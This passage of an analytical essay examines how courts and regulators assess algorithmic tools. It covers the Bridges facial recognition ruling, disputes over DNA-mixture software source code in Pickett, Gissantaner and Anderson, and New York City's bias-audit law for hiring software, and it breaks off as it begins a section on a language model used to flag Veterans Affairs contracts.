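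The Court of Appeal could decide its case without resolving any technical dispute. The New Jersey judges had a harder task, because the two sides disagreed about which scientists were competent to assess whether the program worked.

### Faces on a watchlist

South Wales Police used a system called AFR Locate about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, mostly at large public events. Cameras on police vehicles or posts filmed passers-by. NEC's NeoFace Watch software turned each face into a set of measurements and compared these with the faces on a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. Each comparison produced a similarity score. If a score passed a threshold, the system alerted an officer, who compared the two pictures and decided whether colleagues nearby should approach the person. Manufacturers generally suggest a threshold, but most such systems let the user change it.

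Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was twice near police facial recognition cameras in Cardiff, in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition the following March. He was not on a watchlist. The first time, the system reported ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and police made two arrests. Bridges challenged the force under privacy, data protection and equality law. He lost in the lower court, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three of his five grounds. One of the three concerned officers' discretion over whom to look for and where, and another concerned a data protection assessment that failed to deal with this problem.

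The third was the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider whether a policy could discriminate. The lower court had found "an air of unreality" in this complaint. It said that the force had no reason in April 2017 to suspect that the software might discriminate, and that there was still no firm evidence that it did.

Bridges's expert witness, Anil Jain, said that researchers had found bias in common facial recognition systems. A Mr Roberts, the head of global facial recognition at an NEC subsidiary, gave evidence for the force and replied that Jain had described systems in general, not NeoFace. NEC trained its algorithm in laboratories, typically released a new version every year, and did not train it further at customers' sites. Roberts said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities.

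Jain answered that this was not enough to rule out bias. Someone would have to examine the demographic make-up of the training data, and NEC would not release the details. He conceded that he therefore could not say whether AFR Locate discriminated, but added that the police could not say either.

The Court of Appeal declined to choose between the two witnesses. It ruled against the force because the force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software had no unacceptable bias. NEC's wish for confidentiality "may be understandable", but it did not excuse the force from "its own, non-delegable, duty". The fact that the project was only a trial did not excuse the force either, since a public body has all the more reason to gather such information before or during a trial. The court also noted that there was no clear evidence of actual bias.

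### Could only the vendor have checked?

*Bridges* fits Cofone and Strandburg's account better than the hospital cases do. The police were accountable to the public for a property of their tool, but the vendor held the training data and refused to disclose them for testing. The police ordinarily kept children off watchlists because the system was less accurate on young faces, so they knew that accuracy could vary between groups, but they never checked whether it also varied by race or sex.

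The force did have an overall limit of one false alert in 1,000, but such a limit can hide a large disparity between groups. Suppose 10,000 people pass the cameras, 9,000 White and 1,000 Black, and the system wrongly flags five people in each group. The ten false alerts are within the limit, but the system has wrongly flagged 1 in 1,800 White passers-by and 1 in 200 Black passers-by.

The police could probably have discovered such a disparity without NEC's confidential information, although they would have needed it to explain the cause. Jain wanted to see the training data, but knowing whether a training set is balanced does not establish whether error rates are equal across groups. The force could have tested this more directly by recruiting volunteers of known sex and ethnicity, putting some of them on a mock watchlist, walking all of them past the cameras and counting the errors in each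 group.

Records from ordinary deployments would have been a poor substitute for a planned test. AFR Locate immediately deleted the image of anyone it did not match, which protected privacy but removed the totals needed to calculate false alarm rates by group. Camera footage was kept for 31 days, so someone could have counted passers-by, but nobody would have known how many people on the watchlist the system had missed. A data scientist would see the need for a planned test, and a police officer would know which lighting, crowds and watchlists to reproduce.

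The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, took this approach in a later independent test of NeoFace for the Metropolitan and South Wales police forces, published in 2023. At a threshold of 0.6 it found no statistically significant difference in false alarms between ethnic groups, but at lower thresholds Black people were more likely to trigger one. Fairness therefore depends partly on a setting that the police control, and a vendor's assurance about its training data would not have revealed this.

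Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, ask how courts should divide the burden of testing for discrimination between the government and the person affected. Under *Bridges*, the government bears the burden of making reasonable enquiries. This seems right because a passer-by has even less access to the software than the police do.

Judges also need little technical skill to apply the ruling, because they can tell whether a police force made enquiries without knowing how face matching works. They would need more skill once a force produces a test, because they would have to decide whether the test was adequate, for example whether it used the same threshold that officers use on the street.

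### Reading a mixture of DNA

In April 2017 two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby and found two guns and a ski mask. The samples from the guns did not meet the criteria for ordinary DNA analysis. Prosecutors sent the data to a private company, Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele program identified Pickett as a source of DNA on one gun and the mask.

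TrueAllele's programmers wrote its statistical model by hand instead of training it on labelled cases, so it is not a learned proxy. *Pickett* is relevant because the court had to decide whose expertise counts when a program combines two fields.

Forensic scientists compare DNA at a standard set of places in the genome, called loci. A person has two variants at each locus, one from each parent. Three variants at one locus therefore mean that at least two people left DNA, but not who left which. Small samples are harder still, because some of a person's variants may be missing and contamination may add others. Programs such as TrueAllele weigh the possible explanations and report a likelihood ratio:

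*LR* = P(*D* | the suspect contributed) / P(*D* | an unrelated person contributed instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the DNA data, *D*, are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if the suspect did not. It does not mean that the suspect is 1,000 times more likely than not to have contributed. Suppose 10,001 people are equally likely to have touched a gun. Before the test, the odds on any one of them are 1 to 10,000. Multiplying by a ratio of 1,000 gives odds of 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%.

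Pickett's lawyers asked for TrueAllele's source code. Cybergenetics offered a supervised inspection on a computer that accepted no storage devices. Inspectors could take handwritten notes, and any breach would carry an automatic $1 million penalty. The code has about 170,000 lines, and Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, estimated that reading it at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years.

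Nathaniel Adams, the systems engineer who advised the defence, objected that he would not be able to run the code and that a ban on email would restrict his consultations with experts in biology and statistics. In terms of the earlier worked example, Cybergenetics was offering to let one reviewer see the files while making it hard for the reviewers to combine their findings.

### Why the court wanted software engineers

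The trial judge refused the request, but the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed his decision. New Jersey's criminal courts then used the *Frye* test, which required scientific evidence to rest on a method generally accepted in its field. The appeal judges held that TrueAllele belongs to more than one field. Geneticists can judge whether its model of DNA mixtures is sound, but they may not know whether the code implements that model correctly, which is a question for computer scientists.

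Prosecutors pointed to 36 validation studies. Seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six. None of the 36 examined the source code. Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, added that the version used on Pickett's samples was newer than every study, so later changes could have introduced errors the studies could not have caught.

The court also compared TrueAllele with a breathalyser. A laboratory can check a breathalyser by testing the same person's blood, but no second measurement gives the true likelihood ratio for a DNA sample. The judges concluded that examining the code was the closest substitute. They ordered disclosure of the code and development records, including bug reports and change logs, under a protective order to keep them confidential. Future defendants must show a particular need for such access, as Pickett had done.

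The best evidence for this approach comes from the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. FST had passed several validation studies. When a federal judge made its code available, reviewers found that the program silently dropped some loci from its calculation, a step its makers had not described in their publications. Dropping these loci led FST to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. Someone who compared only its published method with its typical results could easily have missed the fault.

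The court's other example, a competing program called STRmix, is weaker. At one point the court credits independent code reviewers with uncovering an error that affected 60 cases, but it later concedes that testing had first detected STRmix's errors. *Incorrect comments relating to STRmix in State of New Jersey v Corey Pickett* (STRmix, 2021), published by the program's developer, also disputes some of the claims about it in briefs to the court. The developer has an interest in defending its program, but the court's own concession shows that outside testing can find faults in code too.

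### A trial judge appoints her own experts

A month after *Pickett*, a federal appeals court accepted STRmix evidence in *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), in an opinion by Judge Sutton. Police had found a pistol in a chest belonging to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate. STRmix attributed 7% of the DNA on the gun, about eight or nine cells, to the smallest of three contributors and gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million for Gissantaner.

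Both sides in the Gissantaner case called experts, but the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan (2019) found the initial evidence neither clear nor complete enough. It asked the parties to suggest names and appointed two experts of its own, Michael Coble and Dan Krane. Both considered the DNA software STRmix reliable in general, but only one considered it reliable for this sample. The trial judge excluded the STRmix evidence, and a group of scholars defended her decision in a brief to the appeals court. According to Duke Law (2020), she had focused on the state police laboratory's failure to validate STRmix properly on samples as complex as Gissantaner's.

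The appeals court found that Krane, one of the appointed experts, was not independent. He was president of the firm that employed Gissantaner's own expert, and he had already worked on the case for the defence. Prosecutors had told the trial judge this, but she still treated him as independent. That left one neutral expert, who supported the evidence.

Appointing experts for a narrow speciality is difficult because a judge who does not know the field depends on the parties for names, and most people who know the software have worked for one side or the other. Adams, for example, advised Pickett, appeared as an expert in *Gissantaner*, and had reviewed the code of both FST and STRmix.

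Sutton also held that the trial judge had asked the wrong questions. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods, reliably applied. Under the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision, judges consider whether a method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate and whether the relevant scientists accept it. A method can meet the first two criteria even if everyone who tested it or wrote the peer-reviewed articles is connected to its developer. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had addressed STRmix, at least two of them by outsiders. In one study of 300,000 people whose DNA was not in a mixture, STRmix produced results wrongly suggesting that about 1% of them had contributed to it, mostly with low likelihood ratios.

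The trial judge had a better point about this sample than the reversal suggests. The state laboratory had tested STRmix on mixtures with even smaller contributions, but its supplementary data did not include the likelihood ratios or false positive rates from those tests, so the judge could not see how well the software had performed. However, the government had offered more data and the judge had declined them.

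An instrument can show that a sample is near the instrument's limits without being reliable at those limits. A kitchen scale, for example, can show that a letter is very light without weighing it to the nearest gram. It is therefore consistent to trust STRmix's estimate that a contributor left 7% of the DNA and still doubt the program because 7% is so little, though Sutton found this odd.

### The same program, five years later

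In March 2026 another federal appeals court considered TrueAllele itself and reached a different view from New Jersey's judges. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, police had found a gun in a bag with Anderson's identity card, and TrueAllele had produced a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. Judge Bove (2026) wrote that the evidence was "reliable enough" and that the defence did not need the source code.

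| | *Pickett* (2021) | *Gissantaner* (2021) | *Anderson* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | TrueAllele | STRmix | TrueAllele |
| Legal test | General acceptance (*Frye*) | Reliability (Rule 702) | Reliability (Rule 702) |
| Access to source code | Ordered, under protection | Not disputed on appeal | Refused |
| Computer scientists' view | Part of the relevant field | Criticism from a subset did not defeat acceptance | Outside the relevant field |
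| Result | Disclosure, then a further hearing | Evidence admissible | Evidence admissible |

The legal tests explain part of the difference, but the federal judges also defined the relevant scientific community more narrowly. Anderson's experts said computer scientists and software engineers had not accepted TrueAllele. Bove replied that the relevant field was forensic DNA identification. Because scientists of every kind use software, he saw no obvious limit to a rule requiring software engineers to approve it.

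This objection is serious because a court cannot hold a hearing on the source code of every spreadsheet. Courts could require software expertise only when the program itself produces the incriminating conclusion and no outside measurement can confirm that conclusion in the case at hand. TrueAllele would meet this condition, but a program that only stores or displays laboratory readings would not.

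Although Anderson's lawyers were refused the code, they had access to the algorithm, a computer running TrueAllele, about 27,000 DNA profiles for comparison and a log of changes to the code. Cybergenetics had also run five unaffiliated programs on the same data, and each gave a similar ratio. This agreement is good evidence against a coding error in TrueAllele, because the same error would be unlikely to appear in five other programs. It is weaker evidence about assumptions that all six programs might share, and Cybergenetics ran the comparison itself.

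A defence expert said that software averages six errors per thousand lines, which would mean about 1,000 errors in TrueAllele's 170,000 lines. Bove was right to give this average little weight, because many of the errors might be harmless and the defence did not connect the figure to any fault in TrueAllele.

His account of the code itself is less convincing. He called it "just a compilation of words and programmer syntax" that implements an algorithm the defence already had, but the dispute was over whether the code implements that algorithm correctly. In FST's case, the code did something the published method did not mention.

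### What tests can show about a trillion

Some statistics clarify what outside testing can and cannot establish. Let *S* mean that the suspect contributed and *U* that an unrelated person did. If the program's model is correct, the average likelihood ratio across all data that could arise under *U* is

Σ P(*D* | *U*) × [P(*D* | *S*) / P(*D* | *U*)] = Σ P(*D* | *S*) ≤ 1

Likelihood ratios are never negative, so if more than one non-contributor in 1,000 had a ratio of at least 1,000, those people alone would push the average for non-contributors above 1. A correct program's average can't exceed 1, so it gives a ratio of *x* or more to at most one non-contributor in *x*.

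Nobody can verify the likelihood ratio in a single case, but testers can check whether a program's ratios are well calibrated over many cases, and they don't need the source code to do it. Among 300,000 people known not to have contributed to a DNA sample, a correct program should give ratios of 1,000 or more to about 300 at most. The *Pickett* court therefore went too far in treating the code as the closest substitute for a true value of the ratio.

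Such a test cannot check very large ratios. With 300,000 non-contributors, a tester would expect to see no ratios near 49 million whether the program was right or exaggerated such ratios tenfold. The government's expert in *Anderson* estimated the chance of a false match at about one in 146 trillion. That chance is too small to measure by counting mistakes, so the estimate must depend on the model. Reviewing both the statistics and the code adds most where testing cannot check the result, although a jury might find a ratio of a million nearly as persuasive as one of a trillion.

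### Where judges get their knowledge

Courts usually rely on experts whom the parties hire, and the best-informed expert may also have the largest personal stake. Perlin has both kinds of expertise, with degrees in chemistry, mathematics, medicine and computer science, but he also founded the company that sells TrueAllele. In *Bridges*, Jain had no such stake in NeoFace, but he could not examine it.

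Protective orders can give an independent expert the same access as a vendor. New Jersey's Supreme Court had already used this approach for a breathalyser, and the outside review found significant errors in its code. However, the expert may be unable to use the findings in other cases. One of Anderson's experts had seen TrueAllele's code under a protective order in *United States v. Ellis*, though he had wanted more access. At Anderson's hearing he identified no specific fault from that review, and the defence had not asked the earlier court to relax the order so that he could discuss one. Bove counted this against the request for the code. That inference is reasonable, but the case also shows how an order that protects a trade secret can make an expert start again with each defendant.

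The Superior Court of New Jersey counted eighteen courts that had refused independent review of the code for TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program. Many had relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania decision, which had relied on two studies that TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, wrote or co-wrote. The New Jersey judges called the result a "house of cards". If the later courts mainly trusted the first, the eighteen rulings provide much less reassurance than eighteen independent checks would.

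Training gives judges some knowledge that doesn't come from the parties. The fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for American federal judges, includes a chapter on artificial intelligence. The Federal Judicial Center, which educates those judges, has an account of the *Gissantaner* hearing on its website. General instruction can prompt a judge to ask who tested a system and on what data, but it doesn't cover what happened in a particular laboratory. Judges still need party experts and protective orders for that, though training makes both more useful.

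A proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary's rules committee published a draft for comment in August 2025. Even if it receives every later approval, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

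The draft would close a gap that lets a party present a program's output through a witness who cannot explain it. It would have changed little in the DNA cases, because the prosecutors did call experts. It also would not settle whether a judge should ask geneticists, software engineers or both.

### Can judges examine design decisions?

The law professor Andrew Selbst and his colleagues argue that courts can and should examine the design decisions behind machine learning and other technologies. The opposing view is that judges cannot learn enough to do this well and should leave it to specialists or the market. Sutton himself wrote that the science and software behind STRmix are "beyond the ken of most jurors and judges".

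The opinions contain some support for this pessimism. The New Jersey judges, who stressed the need for a working knowledge of software, described the likelihood ratio as comparing the probability that the suspect contributed with the probability that someone else did. This reverses the definition, which compares the probability of the data under each explanation. Bove wrote that a "positive" ratio supports the suspect's presence. That is true of the ratio's logarithm, but the ratio itself supports the suspect's presence only if it is greater than one.

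Neither mistake seems to have decided an appeal, but a juror who made the first one could badly overestimate the strength of the evidence. Sutton, by contrast, quoted a correct definition and explained its limits. He pointed out that eight or nine of Gissantaner's cells could have reached the gun without Gissantaner touching it, perhaps through a handshake with his roommate. Judges can evidently learn the important points if someone explains them well.

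Judges can also scrutinise this software without reading code. The judges in *Bridges* needed only to ask whether the police had checked for bias, and those in *Pickett* needed to recognise that checking a genetic model differs from checking a program. Many design decisions are easier to discuss than the mathematics behind them. For example, a DNA analyst has to enter how many people they assume contributed to a mixture. A judge can ask for a second run with four contributors instead of three and see how much the likelihood ratio changes.

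## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, bars employers from using certain software to assess applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The law requires this audit even if nobody has complained, whereas a court examines a decision system only after somebody has sued. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues call it the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial systems.

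The law covers hiring and promotion software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, ranking or other simplified output that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define "substantially" narrowly, so an employer needs an audit only if it relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two companies combine the same product's score with an interview. If the score counts for 60% of the decision at one and 40% at the other, only the first needs an audit.

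The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for obtaining the audit, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The employer must publish a summary that gives the source of the data, the results for each group, and the number of applicants whose sex or ethnicity is unknown. It must also notify applicants who live in the city ten business days before it uses the tool. The law does not require the employer to act on bad results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The department enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

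The department does not approve auditors. Its guidance defines an auditor as someone who exercises "objective and impartial judgment". It excludes anyone who works for the employer or vendor, helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or has a significant financial interest in either company. These exclusions guard against auditors who have a reason to be lenient. However, the guidance mentions no qualification in statistics or hiring, so someone who doesn't know what to look for could still qualify.

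### The impact ratio

Every audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a group *g*,

impact ratio of *g* = selection rate of *g* / highest selection rate of any group

If software selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. Local Law 144 sets no threshold for this ratio, but federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection procedure disadvantages a group.

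When a tool scores applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This measure can miss a large gap in interview rates. Suppose the call centre from the earlier example has 4,000 male and 4,000 female applicants, and 2,000 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the company has time to interview only the 1,000 highest scorers, and 700 of them are men, then 17.5% of men and 7.5% of women get interviews, a ratio of 0.43. A recruiter would know how many applicants the company interviews, and a statistician would know that equal shares above the median do not imply equal shares at the top.

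The impact ratio also doesn't measure whether the score is related to the job. Given enough applicants, software that scored people at random would select men and women at nearly the same rate, so its impact ratio would be close to 1, even though the scores would be useless to the employer and unfair to good applicants. The error rates in the reoffending cases had their own limits, but they did compare predictions with later outcomes, whereas an auditor can calculate an impact ratio without knowing how anyone performed on the job.

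Testing whether a score predicts performance is a task for occupational psychologists, who study how people do their jobs and how to select them. At the call centre, a psychologist would establish what good employees do, choose a measure of it, and compare employees' scores with their later work. The same knowledge helps to interpret a low ratio. A lifting test with a ratio of 0.67 may reflect what a warehouse job demands, or it may use a weight that nobody in the warehouse lifts. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on its writers' experience as auditors to set criteria for New York's audits, argues that purely mathematical views of bias are not enough to capture its effects or prevent discrimination.

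### Whose applicants are in the data?

Auditors normally calculate the ratios from records of how the tool treated real applicants. An employer may rely on an audit that pools records from several companies if the employer contributed some of its own records or is using the tool for the first time. The department sets no minimum contribution, and the pooled records can come from hiring for different kinds of jobs.

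Pooling can hide a disparity at one company. Suppose the employer that selected 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women adds its 200 applicants to 9,800 from other companies, where the software selected half of the 4,900 men and half of the 4,900 women. In the pool, 2,510 of 5,000 men and 2,490 of 5,000 women were selected. The ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.99, and the employer may publish the pooled figure.

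If there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data. The department has set no requirements for test data and no standard for significance, although the published summary must explain where the data came from. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also largely let the auditor decide how to gain access to a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A data scientist could judge whether the test data resemble a particular employer's applicants, but only with records that the employer or the vendor holds.

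### Who pays whom

The city has delegated the checking through several parties.

| Party | Task under the law | Paid by | Information it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department | Enforce the law | The city | Complaints and whatever employers publish |
| Employer | Obtain an audit and publish a summary | n/a | Its own applicants' records and employees' later performance |
| Auditor | Calculate the ratios | The employer or the vendor | What the employer and vendor provide |
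| Vendor | None | The employer | The model, its training data and often other customers' results |

The vendor has the most technical information but no duty to share it. Wright and colleagues explain that a city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. They add that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the model and its training data. An auditor can calculate impact ratios without that access, but would need it to explain a low ratio or find out whether the vendor has changed the model since the last audit.

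Auditors are paid by the companies they assess, which is a well-known source of leniency. The department bars auditors from having a financial interest in those companies, but it evidently does not count the fee, since that would rule out all paid audits. A vendor may also commission an audit of its own tool and coordinate the data collection. Wright and colleagues cite studies of air pollution that found false data from regulated firms and their third-party auditors, but they could not determine whether anything similar happens in New York.

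Few firms conduct these audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, identified 11 auditors behind the reports they collected, and three firms (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) accounted for 56% of the reports. Another audit firm, Eticas, has built software that automates the work. Its founder and lead data scientist, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), describe the software in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They have a commercial interest in it, but they list data reliability and the choice of metrics among the challenges they faced. If software can produce the legal minimum, an employer that wants only a compliant report has little reason to pay for someone who understands its jobs.

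Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed people in the audit industry. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary, auditors reported trouble getting the data they needed and worried that loose rules would let bad actors choose the most flattering data. *Null Compliance* reports that some interviewees thought many, if not most, of the tools on the market violated the four-fifths rule. Several audit providers said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. These recollections come from people who sell audits and would benefit from stricter rules, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. But auditors are among the few people who see unpublished results.

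### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues sent 155 students to look for audits as a job seeker would. The students searched the websites of 391 employers, drawn at random from a longer list, mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask what the students had missed.

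Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the required notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Students who found no audit had clicked through an average of 19 pages. The sample leans towards professional jobs, and the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

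A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may use no such software, or it may have decided that its software does not "substantially" assist anyone. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has published nothing and outsiders cannot tell whether it is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and only the employer knows how much weight its recruiters give the software's score.

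The 18 postings contained 13 different reports with 386 impact ratios, of which nine were below 0.8. (The paper also gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, which does not match this count.) Employers had left out another 20% of the ratios, as the rules allow for groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous applicants.

Wright and colleagues suspect that employers withhold bad results. An applicant's lawyer or the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal discrimination law, could use a low ratio against the employer. By comparison, violating the city's law costs an employer at most $547,500 a year. The EEOC removed its guidance on this subject in 2025, according to Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026), but the federal statutes still apply to automated hiring decisions.

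### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations. These included audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. By one industry estimate, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but not all such software falls under the law.

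In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is a share of audits, while the earlier nine out of 386 is a share of individual ratios, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. The 13 earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each, and the nine low ones could have been spread across as many as nine reports. The later figure also weakens the suspicion that employers publish only favourable results, though it doesn't cover the audits they never posted.

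All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from sex alone. The researchers then checked how reliable the published figures were and found problems with the data in most audits.

Some applicants' race or sex was missing in 83% of audits, and in several audits more applicants had missing information than complete information. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose a group has *n* applicants with known details, of whom the software selected *s*, and *x* more applicants have unknown details. If all *x* belonged to the group, its selection rate would lie between

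*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

If a tool selected 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's would be 0.9. If it also rejected 50 applicants who did not state their sex, and all of them were women, counting them would lower the women's rate to 45 of 150, or 30%, and the ratio to 0.6.

On this extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues concede that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the share fell to 28%. That is still high enough that a reported ratio of 0.85 or 0.9 is poor evidence of equal treatment.

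Test data appeared in 16% of reports. In at least one audit, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the result described the random numbers, not the hiring tool. Another audit used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Anyone with a basic knowledge of data science would reject the random scores, but a human-resources manager who read only the table of ratios would see a good result.

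The researchers also found reports from different employers that contained many identical figures. All of these reports came from DCI, and nearly all covered tools made by the vendor HireVue. Pooled data may explain the repetition and would be legal, but readers often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit. In 62% of audits, the researchers could not identify which job the employer used the tool for. An occupational psychologist could not judge whether a tool's scores suit a job without knowing what the job is.

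More than half of the audits (54%) reported at least one impact ratio above 1. This should be impossible under the city's definition, since the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate. The usual cause was disagreement over which groups could serve as the comparison group. An auditor might rule out a small group with the highest rate as the comparison group but still report its ratio.

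Companies made confident claims despite these weaknesses. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave "pass" marks to tools even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool, though it may have failed some in audits that employers chose not to post.

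### How one violation became seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

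Timko and Schmidt give the fullest account of the 17 potential violations in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI, one of the firms whose audits the department is supposed to check. The potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. Anyone with a checklist can find some of them, such as a summary that lacks a required date, but judging the data and methods takes some statistics.

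The department acknowledged its limited technical capability and had arranged for help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). But it did not consistently use that help when deciding whether a tool fell under the law. DLA Piper adds that the department did not consult the technology office or use its own "Enforcement Workbook" when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

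Lack of expertise in the city government is therefore a poor explanation on its own. Another office had the expertise, and some of the necessary knowledge was presumably in the workbook, but the department seldom asked that office for help. Limited knowledge within the department may still explain why. Someone who doesn't know that an impact ratio should never exceed 1 will not see a ratio of 1.2 as a reason to ask for help. The published accounts do not establish whether staff failed to recognise such problems or decided not to pursue them.

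Other failures had little to do with technical knowledge. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department received very few real complaints and did not investigate why. In its guidance, it asks people to give the name and type of the tool, but if the employer never sent the required notice, an applicant is unlikely to know these details.

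Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller's office concluded that the department could investigate proactively but rarely did. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no such power. The 32 reviews were an exception, but they covered only companies that researchers and civil-liberties groups had already identified as having published audits, so a company that used a tool and published nothing would not have been in the sample.

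In its reply, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to consult the technology office, review bias audits more thoroughly, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look systematically for unreported violations, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found, so more technical advice can help only with the cases it opens.

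### New staff and an unfinished framework

The technology office that was meant to supply the expertise had gaps in its oversight of AI. In 2023, after an audit that included the police, schools, child-welfare and buildings departments, the Comptroller criticised the city's "incomplete and ad hoc" approaches to governing its own use of AI. Smart Cities Dive reports that a follow-up in August 2026 found the office had only partially implemented each of the audit's three recommendations. It had not finished setting requirements for approving AI tools or procedures for checking data quality, accuracy and bias.

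According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), city agencies decide which tools to report, and some risk assessments are voluntary. The city's list of its tools is therefore incomplete for much the same reason as the public record of employers' tools. The technology office replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of tools. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which is supposed to assess the risks of city agencies' tools and handle public complaints about them, was due by June. By August the city had budgeted six positions for the office but had announced nothing further about its work.

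The department that enforces Local Law 144 has gained staff. In September 2026 its new commissioner, Sam Levine, announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists with an initial budget of $4 million, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). The department has also proposed a rule that companies cannot escape liability under the city's consumer-protection laws by blaming the technology they used. It and two other city agencies issued a policy statement on enforcing the law against AI, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

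The new division could greatly improve the checks the law already requires. Its data scientists could recalculate the ratios, spot random test data and ask how much of a pooled sample came from the employer. They could not tell from those figures whether a score predicts who will do the job well. The division would need occupational psychologists to assess that, and employers would not have to include the answer in their audits unless the council changed the law.

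## A language model used to review veterans' health contracts

A developer can now build a proxy without records of past cases, by describing in plain English what an organisation is looking for and asking a language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text, to judge each case. In March 2025 a software engineer at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to more than 9 million veterans, asked a language model which of its contracts with private companies the department could cancel.

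The engineer, Sahil Lavingia, worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit that Elon Musk then ran. According to ProPublica, which obtained his code, he had nearly 15 years' experience as a software engineer and entrepreneur but no formal training in AI and no background in health care or government. He started on 17 March and finished a first version the next day with help from AI. A presidential order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA has about 76,000. The tool marked more than 2,000 of them "munchable", Lavingia's word for contracts the department could cancel.

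### Wording in place of a label

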